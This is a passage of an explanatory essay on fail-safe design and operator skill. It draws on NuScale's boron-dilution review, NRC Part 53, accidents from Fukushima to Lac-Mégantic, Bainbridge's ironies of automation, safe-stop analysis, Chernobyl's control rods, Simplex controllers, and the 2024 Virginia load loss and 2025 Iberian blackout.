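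The plan also requires a senior licence holder in the control room and a licensed operator at the controls whenever any reactor contains fuel. During refuelling, another senior operator must be on the plant floor. The NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* includes the same plan among the documents for the company's later design.

### The boron problem

In 2020, reviewers of NuScale's reactor design worried about what operators might do after the passive cooling had worked. Inside each module, hot water rises from the core through a vertical tube called the riser, spills over the top and flows back down outside it, past the steam generator. If an accident lowers the water below the top of the riser, this circulation stops. Water can still boil in the core and condense elsewhere, which removes heat, but the steam carries almost no boron, so nearly boron-free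 water can collect outside the riser.

Suppose the reactor holds 50 tonnes of water with 1,000 parts per million of boron. If 10 tonnes boil away and condense outside the riser, the other 40 tonnes contain 1,250 parts per million. The extra boron makes the chain reaction in the core even less likely to restart, so neutron detectors would give no warning. But the 10 tonnes outside could restart the reaction if they flowed into the core together. The control rods might not be enough to prevent this in a cold core, especially if one had stuck.

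An operator who sees a low water level will naturally want to add water. Analysts for the NRC considered what would happen if the operator added borated water only to the riser. Some of it would flow back into the space outside the riser, but pockets of unborated water could remain near the steam generator. Once the level reached the top of the riser, circulation would resume and could carry this unborated water into the core. The analysts said they could not rule out a return to power without further study. The operator would be making a sensible correction at the wrong time, as the dye factory workers did when they restarted their feed while the mixture was too cold.

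NuScale added holes to the riser so that borated water could mix with the water outside even when the level was low. It also changed the conditions that trigger emergency cooling. *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation*, a critique in the files of the regulator, the NRC, judged these changes inadequate and warned that core damage was possible even if operators did nothing.

Small leaks raised another question, because the water might fall below the new holes before emergency cooling began. NuScale argued that operators would follow their leak procedures and manage the problem. The NRC staff disagreed and held the company to its claim that the plant could protect itself, asking for calculations that assumed no help from operators or from the system that normally adds water.

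The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, also examined the changes. According to an NRC record of one meeting, a member said that the changes dealt with boron dilution when the steam generators were removing the heat, but that the concern was now about other conditions. In the NRC's *Report by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee asked to review a "successful recovery strategy" for preventing such accidents. NRC staff agreed in August 2020 that the agency should issue its final safety report, with no open items, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* (2020). The staff found the design acceptable, but the committee's request shows that a safe recovery still required a procedure and operators who understood why adding water could be dangerous.

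### A lighter licence for some operators

NuScale had to ask for exceptions because the existing rules assumed conventional reactors. Part 53, the NRC's new optional rules for advanced reactors, provides for plants that depend less on people. The Commissioners approved it on 26 March 2026 and published it on 30 March, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The NRC set it to take effect on 29 April.

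The rule creates a category called "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", which the law firm Perkins Coie describes as plants that can meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit the effects of an accident. These plants can use "generally licensed reactor operators" instead of operators whom the NRC licenses individually. An NRC general licence covers everyone who meets set conditions, without an individual application. Part 53 still requires training and qualifications, so the main change is that the NRC no longer checks each operator itself and relies more on the plant's owner.

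This is the closest that American regulators have come to Weinberg's idea, and the boron problem suggests how they should apply it. A plant that needs no operator action can still be vulnerable to operator mistakes. Before accepting a lighter licence, the NRC needs to know which mistakes could defeat the passive protection, including those operators might make days after the accident.

According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, Part 53 also allows for smaller crews and remote operation, and it would let manufacturers load fuel at the factory and ship the reactor to its site. These options suit microreactors, which are small enough to transport whole and could supply isolated places that have few specialists. Factory loading would move a skilled job from the site to the manufacturer. Remote operation would make the operator depend on a data link, so the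 designer would have to decide what the reactor does when the link fails and who travels to the site if it does not restart. The National Research Council had already described a gas-cooled design in which a single operator would monitor the automatic start-up, running and shutdown of two reactors.

### Which stages still need trained people

The NuScale decisions and Part 53 allow equipment to detect the danger, trigger a shutdown and carry it out in accidents that analysts have foreseen. Equipment can also hold the reactor in a safe state for an initial period that depends on the design. The NuScale plan still keeps licensed operators at the controls at all times, so the NRC has kept human judgement as a backup for detecting the danger and for triggering and carrying out the shutdown.

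Trained people are still essential later on, when keeping the reactor in a safe state requires someone to add water, repair equipment or change the method of cooling. They also have to decide when a restart is safe, which in a NuScale module can depend on where the boron has gone.

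## Which skills were still needed when fail-safe devices met real accidents?

Five serious failures between 1983 and 2013 involved equipment that was supposed to be fail-safe. In two of them, at Fukushima Daiichi and Lac-Mégantic, operators lacked a skill that mattered. In the other three, at Salem, Clapham Junction and Fort Totten, the people who lacked the needed skill were mainly those who had installed, tested or maintained the equipment. These cases only partly fit a well-known 1983 argument that automation leaves operators with the hardest work and too little practice at it.

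### A condenser with two safe directions

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had two isolation condensers, which are passive coolers. Steam from the reactor rises into tubes in a tank of water, condenses and runs back by gravity, while the water in the tank boils away into the open air. The American Nuclear Society explains that the steam line is normally open and the return line closed. When the reactor's pressure gets too high, the return valves open and natural circulation begins. The tank holds enough water for about eight hours, after which someone has to refill it.

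The condensers could have made a great difference in March 2011. Unit 1 produced about 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power, and the tsunami arrived about 50 minutes after the earthquake had shut the reactor down. By the decay-heat approximation used earlier, the reactor would have boiled away about 134 tonnes of water over the next eight hours, or about 17 tonnes an hour, which a fire engine can pump.

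But the condensers' pipes carried radioactive steam out of the containment, and a broken pipe would have released it and drained the reactor. A detection circuit closed valves in the pipes if it sensed a break. The designers had made the circuit fail-safe in the usual way, so it also closed them if it lost power. The tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment, including the circuit's power supply. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the valves closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on. Electric motors moved the valves, so the valves could close only if the circuit lost power slightly before the motors did.

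Two fail-safe rules conflicted, because the valves should close after a pipe break but open in a blackout if the pipes are intact. The designers gave priority to the pipe break, which made some sense because an earthquake can break pipes and cut the power at the same time. But their choice made the passive cooling unavailable in a complete blackout, when the plant most needed it.

The operators then had to work out what the valves had done, with no power for their instruments. They had been switching one condenser on and off by hand to keep the reactor from cooling too fast, and it was off when the tsunami struck. The *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations lists, as the first problem in the plant's response, that managers wrongly believed for hours that the condenser was still cooling the reactor.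 A working condenser sends steam out of the building, so someone who had seen one at full output could have checked by looking, but almost nobody at the plant had experience running it.

Staff who knew that the condenser had stopped would have had a reason to look for another source of water much sooner. Even so, better knowledge might not have saved the reactor. Some of the valves were inside the containment, where nobody could reach them. TEPCO, the plant's owner, has also studied whether hydrogen, which would not have condensed with the steam, reduced the condenser's performance.

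### Worn breakers and a loose wire

Operators at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey responded well when poorly maintained fail-safe devices failed. Each of the two circuit breakers that could cut power to the control rods had an undervoltage attachment, a latch that should open the breaker when its coil loses voltage. On 25 February 1983, with unit 1 at 12% power, the water in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system cut the voltage to the coils, but both attachments stuck and the rods stayed up. The operators tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later, according to the NRC.

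The manual trip worked because it used different hardware. NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) explains that in some designs the automatic signal went only to the undervoltage attachment, while the manual signal also went to a separate "shunt" coil. This coil opens the breaker when it receives current, so it is not fail-safe against a power cut. After the incident, engineers nevertheless added a second trip mechanism that energizes the shunt coil. The two mechanisms complement each other because a power cut disables only the shunt coil and a sticking latch disables only the undervoltage attachment.

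Both breakers had also failed three days earlier, at 20% power. The operators had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, which hid the failure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* notes that control room indications and computer data showed the failure, but the staff did not notice and restarted the reactor. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then. Single breakers at the plant had also stuck in August 1982 and January 1983.

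NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear caused by improper maintenance. *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*, from What is Nuclear, adds that the plant lacked an adequate preventive maintenance programme and paid too little attention to information from the manufacturer. Either breaker could have stopped the reactor alone, but the same poor maintenance had affected both, a shared failure like those in the calculations for shutdown valves. NRC's *Information Notice No. 83-18* (1983) also mentions breaker failures, reported the following month, at two reactors at San Onofre in California.

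During new signalling work at Clapham Junction in London, a technician left an old wire in a relay room, loose at one end and still live. Ford (2018), in *A temporary wire left in place was the cause*, describes the technician as overtired and undertrained, and says he neither cut the wire back nor insulated its end with tape. The wire touched a terminal and fed current to a circuit that should have been dead. According to RailTarget, this kept signal WF138 from turning red even when a train was standing in the block beyond it.

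On the morning of 12 December 1988, a driver noticed something wrong with a signal and stopped to report it by telephone. He acted as a careful driver should, but he relied on the signal behind him to protect his train. Another train hit his from behind, killing 35 people and injuring 484. RAIB's *Report 19/2018* (2018) recalls that the public inquiry found serious weaknesses in how British Rail managed the design, modification, testing and commissioning of signalling. Hidden's *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (1989) recommended, among other remedies, that each new project have one clearly identified person in overall charge.

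A temporary wire caused a similar failure at London Waterloo in August 2017, when a train left the platform towards a set of points in the wrong position. RAIB found that Network Rail and some of its contractors had not ensured that the people who designed, tested and commissioned the signalling had all the necessary skills. It feared that the railway was forgetting the lessons of Clapham. The driver saw the points and braked, although drivers are not expected to check them there, and Rail Engineer reports that the train had slowed to 13 mph (21 km/h) when it collided. RAIB's *Summary of learning* (2023) also covers a failure on the Cambrian lines, where a software-based system lost safety-critical data, so replacing wires with software does not remove the need for skilled designers and testers.

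### A train that the track circuit missed

On 22 June 2009, a Metrorail train in Washington, D.C. ran into a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The track circuit under the stationary train had failed to detect it. The collision shows how a fail-safe response can make a hidden fault more dangerous.

The circuit used a coded signal instead of a battery current, sent through the rails from a transmitter to a receiver, but the principle was the same. NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the official investigation report, traces the failure to an unwanted oscillation in the transmitter. The oscillation travelled to the receiver through the metal equipment racks, bypassing the rails, and resembled the real signal closely enough to hold the relay closed. As at Clapham, the energy that allowed trains to proceed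 came by an unintended path.

Five days before the collision, a crew replaced the part that connects the transmitter to the rails. To make the circuit work with the new part, technicians raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. This was within the permitted range, but it also strengthened the false signal. From then on, the circuit failed to detect almost every train.

Trains on this line received their permitted speed through the same circuit that detected them, so an undetected train received no speed command and its permitted speed defaulted to 0 mph. Most trains had enough momentum to coast into the next block, where detection and speed commands returned. But the train that was later struck was being driven manually behind another train. It entered the faulty block at about 25 mph, although 45 was permitted, and stopped entirely within the block. It would have needed more than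 three times the distance to stop from 45 mph. The control system then commanded the train behind to travel at 55 mph. A curve and a fence hid the stopped train, and by the time it was in full view, the second operator's emergency braking could not prevent the collision.

Washington's transit authority had already seen this kind of failure in 2005, when another circuit, near Rosslyn station, failed to detect two stopped trains in succession. The trains behind were running in automatic mode, but their operators saw the danger and braked, stopping about 50 and 20 feet short. Records later showed that the Rosslyn circuit had been missing trains intermittently since at least 1988.

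Engineers learned from Rosslyn that a circuit could pass a test at its end and still miss a train in the middle. Technicians test a circuit by laying a 0.06-ohm connection across the rails in place of a train. Under a 2005 bulletin, they were also supposed to do this in the middle of the block. After Fort Totten, investigators interviewed five technicians and a supervisor. None of them knew of the bulletin, although the technicians had an average of 15 years' service. The NTSB concluded that a test in the middle would have revealed the fault before the collision. Engineers had also written software to search the records for missed trains and recommended using it every month, but the authority could not produce any record that anyone had done so.

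The technicians were only partly to blame, because they could not have detected the oscillation by following the manufacturer's maintenance instructions. A 1980 analysis of how trains might collide had also left out track circuit failures, so the designers had no plan for them. The controllers had little chance of noticing the fault either. Each week the control centre received about 5,000 alarms for empty blocks that registered as occupied and about 3,000 for occupied blocks that registered as empty. Together, these averaged one alarm every 76 seconds, and the software classed them as minor and cleared them automatically.

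### A parked train with too few handbrakes

On the night of 5 July 2013, a driver working alone parked an oil train on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, above Lac-Mégantic, and set seven handbrakes. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* estimates that the train needed at least 17 and possibly 26. The railway's rules required nine, so following them without a proper test would not have been enough.

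The rules required the driver to test whether the handbrakes could hold the train by themselves. But he left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, so the train stayed still and the test appeared to succeed.

Those air brakes work in the opposite way to Westinghouse's automatic brake. Air pressure pushes them on, so they weaken as the air leaks away. The parked train therefore depended on one locomotive, which was still running to keep up the pressure. Its engine caught fire. Firefighters shut it down and switched off its electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. The railway sent a track foreman who had no experience of operating locomotives. He and the firefighters discussed the train with a traffic controller and then left.

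The air pressure now fell by about 1 pound per square inch per minute, too slowly to trigger the automatic brakes on the cars. Shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll, and it reached 65 mph before it derailed in the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

When the driver tested the brakes, he needed to be able to tell what was holding the train and for how long. The people who dealt with the fire needed the same skill when they shut down the engine, and it was missing both times. The Canadian investigators found that the company's training and supervision were inadequate, particularly for handbrakes, but they could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident.

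Design could have replaced some of this skill. A parking brake applied by a spring and released by air pressure would have gripped harder as the air leaked away. In January 2012, coal cars rolled out of a siding in Alberta. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Insufficient Brakes Applied to Cars Placed in a Siding* explains that the crew had set one handbrake instead of two and that the air brakes had bled off, much as they did at Nantes 18 months later. After the Alberta accident, Canadian National installed derails at the siding, which force a runaway car off the rails before it reaches the main line. After Lac-Mégantic, the investigators called on all Canadian railways to add physical defences against runaways.

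### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make the operator's job harder. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible, which leaves people with, in her words, "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Operators usually have to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

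An operator taking over from an automatic system needs practised manual skills, a good understanding of the plant and up-to-date knowledge of what it is doing. Manual skills and understanding both fade without use. Learning the plant's current state takes time, and Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do it. Someone who suddenly has to take over doesn't have that time, and also needs more skill than usual because the automatic system has probably failed in unusual conditions.

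Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, where operators rarely have to step in, may require the most spending on operator training. She also warned that the first automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had learned on manual plants, and that later operators would not have those skills.

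Bainbridge made an exception for equipment that is simple and cheap to shut down, which should shut down automatically. If a process can wait several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong and shut it down. A process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

| Accident | Main missing skill | Who needed it | Had automation removed the practice? |
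|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima unit 1 | Recognizing that the condenser had stopped | Operators and managers | Yes, the plant had almost never used it |
| Salem | Maintaining the breakers | Maintenance staff | No |
| Clapham Junction | Removing and checking old wiring | Installers and testers | No |
| Fort Totten | Testing the middle of the circuit | Technicians and their managers | No |
| Lac-Mégantic | Setting and testing enough handbrakes | Driver | No, parking was routine |

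Fukushima best fits Bainbridge's argument, because a rare emergency required knowledge the staff had never gained from normal work. Lac-Mégantic fits her point about the tasks automation leaves to people, since nobody had automated parking the train, but the driver's problem was not a lack of practice.

Salem is mixed evidence for the argument. The action was simple, so the operators were able to take over quickly and correctly from a device that almost never fails. But the staff did not notice the first time the automatic trip failed, just as Bainbridge would have expected. The operators' 25-second response was also fast enough only because the reactor was at low power. The Union of Concerned Scientists warns that the same fault at full power could have caused a very serious accident.

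In its report on the Fort Totten collision, the NTSB cites research showing that people tend to miss failures in automation they have learned to trust. However, the two operators at Rosslyn were using the same automation and still stopped in time. Investigators found that the Fort Totten operator had too little time to stop after the stationary train came into full view, which explains the collision better than lost skill does.

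Clapham, Salem and Fort Totten mainly show that the need for skill moved to other workers. Bainbridge concentrated on operators, though she mentioned that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems. Her reasoning also applies to maintenance staff, who, like operators, may rarely see the failure they are supposed to find. In the earlier example of a shutdown system, a component passed about 56 yearly tests before failing one, so a technician could work an entire career without seeing a failed test. Training with deliberately faulty equipment would give technicians some experience of failures, much as simulators do for operators.

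*The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes up Bainbridge's theme and argues that few procedures or automatic systems would succeed without variation in how people work. The Waterloo driver who checked the points is a good example. But the operator of the struck train at Fort Totten also departed from normal practice. He chose manual mode against the rules and drove more slowly than the system allowed, which helped his train to stop in the worst place. A train in automatic mode could have stopped there too in heavy traffic, but his case is a reason not to assume that such variation always adds safety.

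### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports are a biased sample because public inquiries are not held when a breaker opens or a signal turns red as it should. If a type of plant has 1,000 emergencies and operators fail in one out of ten, HSE's typical figure, there will be 100 accidents. If a device with the failure probability calculated earlier, 0.0088, handles those emergencies instead, there will be about nine. Investigators may trace all nine to designers, installers or maintenance staff, but they will not investigate the 91 accidents that the device prevented. The five cases therefore show which skills fail-safe devices depend on, but they are not evidence that relying on operators would have been safer.

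At the rates given earlier, inquiries limited to fatal accidents would have covered fewer than one in about 1,200 of the incidents in which trains passed red signals on British railways.

The bias also works in the other direction, because harmless failures can be mistaken for successes. Salem's first breaker failure would have been recorded as an ordinary manual trip if the second had not prompted a closer look. The Rosslyn circuit intermittently failed to detect trains for more than 16 years before the near-collisions. At Fort Totten, nearly every train lost its speed commands for five days, and investigators found no record that any operator had reported it.

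Unlike the British figures for signalling faults, Washington's alarm counts separate dangerous failures from safe ones. About 3,000 of the 8,000 weekly alarms were for dangerous failures. Many of these alarms may have been false, so they don't give a reliable failure rate. But if only one in a thousand came from a train the system had really failed to detect, there would have been about three such trains a week. After the accident, the authority's engineers began searching the records for missed trains twice a day.

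## For which systems is stopping safe at all?

Whether a system is safe to stop depends on what kind of system it is, what state it is in, and how that state develops if nobody acts. A train can stop on most stretches of line and wait there for hours, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. A batch reactor full of unreacted chemicals can overheat after its valves have closed. A plant that is safe to stop now may be dangerous to stop a few hours later, because its state has changed.

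### The condition for a safe stop

Imagine that every operator and controller stops acting at this moment, and each piece of equipment takes its default action. The system's present state is safe to abandon for a time T if the system then stays clear of harm for all of T. If x(t) is the state after t hours of default action alone, the states that meet this condition form the set

S(T) = {x(0) : x(t) is not harmful at any t from 0 to T}.

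The operating rule is never to leave this set. T must be at least as long as people need to notice the failure, reach the plant and repair it. The condition must also hold for every disturbance the designers expect, such as high demand or a hot day.

To be safe indefinitely, a system also needs a resting point, a harmless state that the default action leads to and that then doesn't change. The steam valve has one, but a reactor that depends on a tank of water doesn't until its decay heat is low enough to escape without that water.

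Suppose a water tower supplies a town with 500 cubic metres an hour and must always keep 1,000 cubic metres for fighting fires. If the control system fails, the pump that fills the tower stops. Then

coping time = (volume in the tank − 1,000) ÷ 500.

For six hours of coping time, the tank has to hold 4,000 cubic metres. Pumping water into a fuller tank uses more electricity because the water has to be lifted higher. If the town installs software to reduce its electricity bill, the software might therefore keep only about 2,000 cubic metres in the tank, which leaves two hours. If a repair crew then needs three hours to restart the pump, the tank will be down to 500 cubic metres by the time they finish, half of what the firefighters need.

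Normal operation wouldn't reveal the problem, because the taps still run and the bill is lower. If pump failures long enough to matter happen once in ten years on average, the software has about a 90% chance of getting through its first year without one and looking better than the cautious setting it replaced. The town can prevent this by making 4,000 cubic metres a minimum that the software can't go below to save money, and by showing staff the coping time in hours next to the water level. The minimum also has to rise with demand. At 800 cubic metres an hour, six hours of coping time requires 5,800 cubic metres.

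A different default action would change the safe set. If the pump kept running when the controls failed, the tank would fill and the surplus could drain through an overflow pipe. This would waste water, but the tower could stay in that state for as long as the electricity lasted.

### Chernobyl's shutdown button

When the staff at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button on 26 April 1986, the reactor was far outside the range of states in which it was safe. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised analysis by the agency's safety advisers, explains how the control rods could at first have made things worse.

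Most of the control rods had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was all the way up, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reactivity in the lower part of the core rose before the absorbing part of the rod arrived. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in, whereas those in a pressurized water reactor drop in within a few seconds.

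This mattered because almost all the rods were up. The staff had planned to test a turbine with the reactor running at 700 megawatts of heat, but the power had dropped to 30 megawatts and they could raise it only to 200. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, and the staff withdrew rods to compensate. With so few rods in the core, boiling also increased the power more strongly. By the time of the test, the chain reactions in the top and bottom halves of the core were almost independent, so a local rise in power at the bottom could grow with little restraint from the top.

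The plant had a rule that should have kept it out of this state, which required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but the staff broke it. They understood the rule as a way of keeping the power evenly spread and did not know that it affected whether the reactor could shut down safely. They probably didn't know the current figure either. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation and became unreliable during the test.

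The rule also described the safe set poorly, because it counted rods without regard to where they were. According to the IAEA advisers, a rod protects well only if its absorbing tip is already where a small movement greatly reduces reactivity. Even without the graphite flaw, the rods would have been too far out to stop the reactor quickly.

An automatic trip might not have helped. The first international report on the accident said that a trip linked to the turbines, which the staff had blocked, would have saved the reactor. The revised analysis withdrew this claim because the trip would have inserted the same rods and might well have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier.

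The advisers could not say for certain what started the power surge. They thought that extra steam from the falling coolant flow had probably contributed, and they called the insertion of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". D'Angelo (1997), in *Sensitivity Study of the Positive Scram Effect Relevant to the Chernobyl Accident*, repeated the calculation with a different computer code. His results agreed with the earlier simulation for the first seconds but could not explain the recorded signals of excessive power.

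The flaw certainly existed. Engineers had found it at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, and the design organization told other plants that it would restrict how far staff could withdraw the rods, but it never did, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. After the accident, the Soviet authorities added fixed absorbers to these reactors, made the rods move faster and displayed the missing figure in the control room.

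### A simple controller in reserve

At Chernobyl, the staff had to enforce the rule themselves, but software can do this instead. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001), combines two controllers (Crenshaw 2008). A complex one, which might include a neural network, normally runs the plant because it performs better. Engineers have verified that the simple one can keep the plant safe from any state in a certain set, called the recoverable region. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the complex one can take the plant out of that region.

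The hard part is finding the edge of the region. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, find it using mathematical functions that prove no path leads from the region to an unsafe state. For the water tower, arithmetic is enough. Suppose the simple controller runs the pump at full power, which supplies water faster than the town uses it. If the monitor checks the level every 15 minutes and the pump takes another 15 minutes to start, the town can use 250 cubic metres before the level stops falling. To keep the level above 4,000 cubic metres, the monitor has to switch to the simple controller at 4,250.

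This safety makes the system less efficient. If the tank holds 6,000 cubic metres, the cost-saving software can use only the top 1,750, whereas without the monitor it could use everything above the fire reserve. The simple controller is also less efficient whenever it is in control. The University of Illinois teaching slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which are based on Sha's own, call the simple part "highly reliable, but lower performance". Automatic train protection similarly makes trains safer but slower. Its braking curve is the edge of the recoverable region, and the brakes are the simple controller.

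The proof also holds only for the plant the engineers analysed. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) points out that a physical failure can change how a system behaves, so the original design may no longer work. If the tower's pump has worn down to 400 cubic metres an hour, it can't keep up with demand of 500, and switching controllers at 4,250 cubic metres only slows the fall. The reserve controller also needs power, unlike a spring or a falling rod. A tank at 2,000 cubic metres can recover if the reserve controller and the pump both work, but if they don't, it is safe to leave for only two hours. An operator who relies on Simplex therefore has to watch two limits, one for when the reserve works and one for when it doesn't.

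Spacecraft planners can often avoid depending on a reserve controller by choosing a path on which a dead engine is harmless. A cargo craft may approach a space station from below, for example. Lower orbits are faster, so a craft that hovers directly below the station has to keep firing its engine to stay there. If the engine dies at 100 metres, the standard equations of orbital motion show that the craft drifts ahead and sinks to 700 metres below the station within half an orbit, or about 46 minutes. If it was rising straight towards the station when the engine died, it never reaches the station's height as long as

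upward speed < √7 × n × distance below the station,

where n is the angular speed of the orbit, about 0.00113 radians per second. The limit is 30 centimetres per second at 100 metres and 3 centimetres per second at 10 metres. Like a train's braking curve, it falls as the distance shrinks, but it requires no working brake. The last few metres are an exception, because docking means touching the station. Planners have to rely there on low speed and spare thrusters.

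### Machines that can't simply stop

An aircraft in flight can't stop safely until it is on the ground, so it has to be fail-operational, which takes more equipment than a safe stop would. Three flight computers can outvote a faulty one, like the voting transmitters in a chemical plant. Both remaining computers then have to work until landing, because if they disagreed, nothing would show which was wrong. If each fails once in 10,000 hours on average, the chance of a failure during a two-hour flight to an airport is about 1 in 2,500. Over another 100 hours in the air, it would be about 1 in 50.

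If an airliner's engines stop, the energy stored in its height lets it glide. From 10,000 metres, an airliner that glides 15 metres forward for each metre it loses can cover 150 kilometres, which takes over 20 minutes at 400 km/h. The pilots still have to fly it and find a runway, so height gives them time but doesn't replace their skill.

Life support allows less time, because a patient who can't breathe unaided has only a few minutes if a ventilator stops. A battery might extend this to an hour, after which a nurse may have to squeeze a bag by hand. The last backup is a trained person, so a hospital that cut staff because its ventilators had batteries would be removing part of the protection. A robotaxi is an easier case because it can stop, although it may block the road.

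A power grid can't stop safely, because hospitals, trains and telephones depend on it. Its generators have to match demand from moment to moment, so when they fall short, the nearest thing to a safe state is a partial stop, in which automatic equipment disconnects some customers to keep supplying the rest.

Customers can store energy to get through a short interruption. Data centres do this on a large scale, as NERC's *Incident Review* explains (NERC sets reliability standards for North American grids). Their batteries take over as soon as the grid voltage dips and last long enough for a diesel generator to start. A 3-megawatt unit that waits five minutes for its generator needs 250 kilowatt-hours. Some centres instead use a heavy flywheel, which keeps a generator turning until a diesel engine takes over. Disconnecting from the grid is therefore a safe state for the owner, and a cautious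 owner will set it to happen early.

### Data centres leaving the grid together

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. The line was in the area of the Virginia utility Dominion, according to PJM, which runs the largest power grid in the United States. The line's protection cut the power within a fraction of a second, then switched it back on several times in case the fault had cleared, as faults caused by lightning often do. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit. NERC counted six short circuits in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but each lowered the nearby voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

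Many data centres in the area counted such dips. Typically, if a centre detected three within a minute, it treated the grid as unreliable and switched to its own generators until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts.

The line's protection and the data centres' equipment had both worked as their owners intended. Together they caused the trouble, because the line's protection kept retrying while the data centres' equipment counted the retries. The grid's operators had always planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but they had not expected or planned for losing so much demand at once.

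The loss was so large because the data centres followed the same rule. Suppose there are 25 data centres of 60 megawatts each, and each one disconnects from the grid after 1 in 100 faults. If they disconnect independently, a fault removes 15 megawatts on average and practically never all 1,500. If they all follow the same rule and experience the same voltage dips, the average is still 15 megawatts, but 1 fault in 100 removes all 1,500. Each owner sees the same reliability in both cases. Shared failures in shutdown valves cause the same problem, although in this case no equipment has failed.

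The event in 2024 did no serious harm. Losing demand makes a grid's frequency and voltage rise. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to 60 in about four minutes, while the voltage rose to 7% above normal before operators lowered it by switching off equipment that was supporting it. The data centres had no reason to see a problem because, according to a commentary in Power Magazine, the grid's difficulties don't appear in a data centre's own event log.

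### The Iberian blackout

Protective trips contributed to the blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut off all electricity in mainland Spain and Portugal and affected more than 50 million people. The final report, by a panel of 49 grid and regulatory experts, found no single cause. It describes how generators disconnected because the voltage was too high, which raised the voltage further.

This happened because of reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it holds the voltage down, and many Spanish power stations were absorbing it that day. When one disconnected, the grid lost this absorption as well as the station's electricity.

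The trouble began with two periods of oscillation in the half hour before the blackout. Operators damped them by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, which also raised the voltage. Just after 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and the voltage rose again. These plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so the cut also reduced how much they absorbed. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates this reduction at about 100 megavars (a megavar is the reactive equivalent of a megawatt).

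*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the sequence of events that followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation trips near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW trips in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
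| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The first trip alone removed 165 megavars of absorption. Just before it, the main grid near Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts, below even the 420-kilovolt limit that most of Europe uses. The equipment that tripped measured the voltage on the other side of a transformer, where it was higher and where the grid's operators generally don't monitor it.

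Spanish rules left a margin of at most 5 kilovolts, or just over 1%, between normal operation and the point at which power stations could disconnect. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that the 400-kilovolt grid was allowed to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while power stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some stations tripped below the required voltage, or tripped at once when they should have waited for a brief spike to pass. According to Digital Substation, at least ten trips broke the rules. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* adds that investigators could not establish the cause of most of the later trips, so it is unclear how much difference better settings would have made.

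Standard checks that morning had shown that the grid could survive the loss of any one component. But Albustami and Taha point out that such checks cover the main grid and not the voltages at which individual power stations trip. Like the 15-rod rule at Chernobyl, the checks left out a factor that determined whether the system was inside its safe set.

The emergency equipment also worked as designed but didn't help. It disconnected customers when the frequency fell, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. But the underlying problem was high voltage, and disconnecting customers leaves lines lightly loaded, which raises the voltage further. The staff could have lowered it by connecting more shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, partly because operators had switched some reactors off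 during the earlier oscillations, when the voltage was low. Reconnecting them had to be decided on and done manually, and the panel judged manual control too slow for the last 38 seconds.

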